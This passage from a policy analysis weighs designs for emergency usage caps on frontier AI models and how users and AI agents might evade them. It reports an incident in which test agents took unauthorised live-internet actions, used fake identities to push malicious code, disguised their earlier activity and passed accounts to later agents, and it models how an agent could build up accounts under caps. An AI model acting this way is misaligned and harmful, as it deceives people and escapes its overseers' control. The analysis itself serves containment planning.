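AI developers are also among the heaviest users of their own models, and they need no customer account, API key or identity check. A throttle on customers could increase this internal use by freeing chips. If a developer uses half its chips to serve customers and cuts that use by 60 per cent, 30 per cent of its chips are freed. If its own research agents then use those chips, the company does as much computing as before, so the leakage measured in chips is 100 per cent.

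This would matter if the model itself were dangerous, because agents inside the company may have more access to its systems than any customer does. It would make no difference if the aim were to stop criminals from using the model.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules on how developers divide their computing power, though its aim is to slow the development of new models. In one version, a developer would have to spend at least 70 per cent of its computing power on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes. In the strictest version, it could use its chips only for customers and would have to leave any chips they don't need idle. Alone, these rules would push computing power towards customers, whereas a throttle does the opposite. If customer use were also capped, the strictest rule would keep the freed chips idle.

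Somebody would have to check that developers follow the rule. The AI Futures Project suggests auditors with the same access as privileged employees or, if the penalties are harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection. It also suggests banning developers from buying AI-generated data, because an outside firm could otherwise get round the rule by generating training data as a paying customer and selling it back to the developer. The EU's AI Act might provide a legal basis for supervision. Ansari cites work concluding that the Act covers most AI systems that companies use internally, but finds that nobody has worked out how to apply its duties to individual requests.

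### Could an AI system get accounts for itself?

So far the evaders have been people. A throttle meant to contain a misbehaving AI agent would also have to deal with the possibility that the agent opens, buys or steals accounts.

In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing the customer checks of financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. They did best at getting money and computing power, the skills closest to account farming, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. But the tasks were simplified, and AISI had not yet seen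 a model try to copy itself without being told to.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, called the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed had conflicting results. Their review only covers models up to mid-2025, so it offers little evidence about current ones. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that advanced agents have since tried to copy themselves in controlled tests.

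The most relevant evidence comes from an accident in July 2026. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to sneak malicious code into a public software project and used several fake identities it had created to press the person in charge to accept it. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

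The agent invented people without being told to. But AISI had given it open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI is also unsure how far the agent thought it was in a fictional test. The agent used several identities as a means to an end and passed accounts to other agents, which is much of what a human account farmer does. The fake identities were on GitHub, though, where a free account requires no payment card, so the incident does not show that an agent could pass a selfie check or keep a paid Claude account open.

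The activity began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice it until the 28th, when its security staff saw data leaving through an anonymity network. They stopped all the runs within an hour. An agent with a three-day head start on a throttle could have built a small stockpile.

An agent that runs on a throttled model has a handicap that human farmers lack, because it has to use its allowance to open new accounts. Suppose opening an account takes 10 units of work and each account lasts ten days. Under a cap of 5 units a day, an account yields 50 units, enough to open five more, so the agent's holdings can grow quickly. Under a cap of 1, it yields 10 units, just enough to open one replacement. Under any lower cap, the agent's accounts dwindle even if it does nothing except open new ones. The agent would also have to pay $30 for each account unless it stole them.

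The figure of 10 units is a guess, and better models will need less. If the work fell to 2 units, an agent under a cap of 1 could again open five accounts for each one it used. The limit also doesn't apply to an agent that runs on stolen model files or an open-weight model, since it can work on any suitable computer without an account.

A provider should also tolerate less leakage in a loss-of-control emergency than in others. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that containment has to stop a system from spreading both globally and locally, because conditions that could not sustain it worldwide may be enough in one region. Leakage of 10 per cent matters little if a throttle is meant to relieve overloaded data centres, but if it is meant to contain an agent that can copy itself, one surviving account may be enough for the throttle to fail.

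### Comparing the designs

To compare caps on people with caps on accounts, suppose that 60 per cent of both light and heavy users verified their identity before the emergency, and that each of the 5,000 evaders has one verified account and nine unverified ones. The provider allows each verified person a total of 5 units a day across all their accounts.

If it gives unverified accounts nothing, each evader gains nothing from having nine extra accounts, but 380,000 light users and 20,000 heavy users lose all access. If it gives each unverified account half a unit, each evader gains 4.5 units. The total gain is 22,500 units, or 0.9 per cent of the intended cut, which is now somewhat larger at 2.53 million units.

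| Design | Leakage through accounts | Main harm to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Total cap of 1.2 million, divided by account | 0% | Heavy users get 2.6 units instead of 5 |
| 5 units per account | 10% | Heavy users get 5 units instead of 50 |
| 5 units per verified person, nothing for others | 0% | 400,000 people lose all access |
| 5 units per verified person, 0.5 per unverified account | 0.9% | 380,000 light users lose half their use |
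| 5 units per account, no new accounts | 10% at the start, 0.5% after 30 days | Nobody new can join |
| Essential users exempt, up to 120% of normal use | Adds up to 0.5 points | Those missing from the list get the ordinary cap |

Compared with a simple cap on each account, the low default for unverified accounts stops about 200,000 units of evasion, but it also takes 190,000 units from light users who had done nothing wrong and 90,000 from unverified heavy users. To save as much with one cap for all accounts, the provider would have to lower it from 5 units to about 0.9. Every light user would then lose about a tenth of their use, 95,000 units in total, but verified heavy users would get 0.9 units instead of 5. The low default therefore suits a provider that wants to keep verified heavy users working, or one that sees anonymous use as the danger.

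A low default also changes which accounts evaders want. Over ten days, a $30 unverified account limited to half a unit a day would cost $6 a unit. The cheapest advertised account that came with a real person's verification cost about $49, or 98 cents a unit if it were allowed 5 units a day. Selective identity checks create little demand for recruited people in normal times, but a throttle that favoured verified accounts would make those accounts the obvious choice for evaders. The provider would need to watch for verified accounts whose use suddenly rose.

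Caps on firms are harder to set than caps on people. Five units might suit a consultant working alone but would be far too few for a company of 2,000. A cap based on staff numbers gives firms a reason to exaggerate their headcount. Past use is harder to fake at short notice, but a cap based on it would give a high limit to a relay that has spent a year building up heavy use behind a shell company.

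The designs work best in sequence. In the first hour, when a provider knows least, it can cap total output and stop new accounts from using the model, neither of which requires information about its users. Over the following days it can move to allowances per verified person, with a small reserve for everyone else, and add essential organisations it had missed. The total cap should stay in place throughout, so that a mistake in the allowances could give the remaining capacity to the wrong users but could not increase it.

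Providers could replace some of the guesses in these calculations with measurements. A provider could halve the limits of a randomly chosen 1 per cent of its accounts for a day, with compensation, and count how much of the lost use reappeared in other accounts with the same cards, addresses or timing. An aggregator could run a similar trial and measure how much use moved to other companies' models. Both trials would miss the best-hidden evaders, and people would behave differently in a real emergency, but even a rough result would be better than assuming 10 per cent or a quarter.
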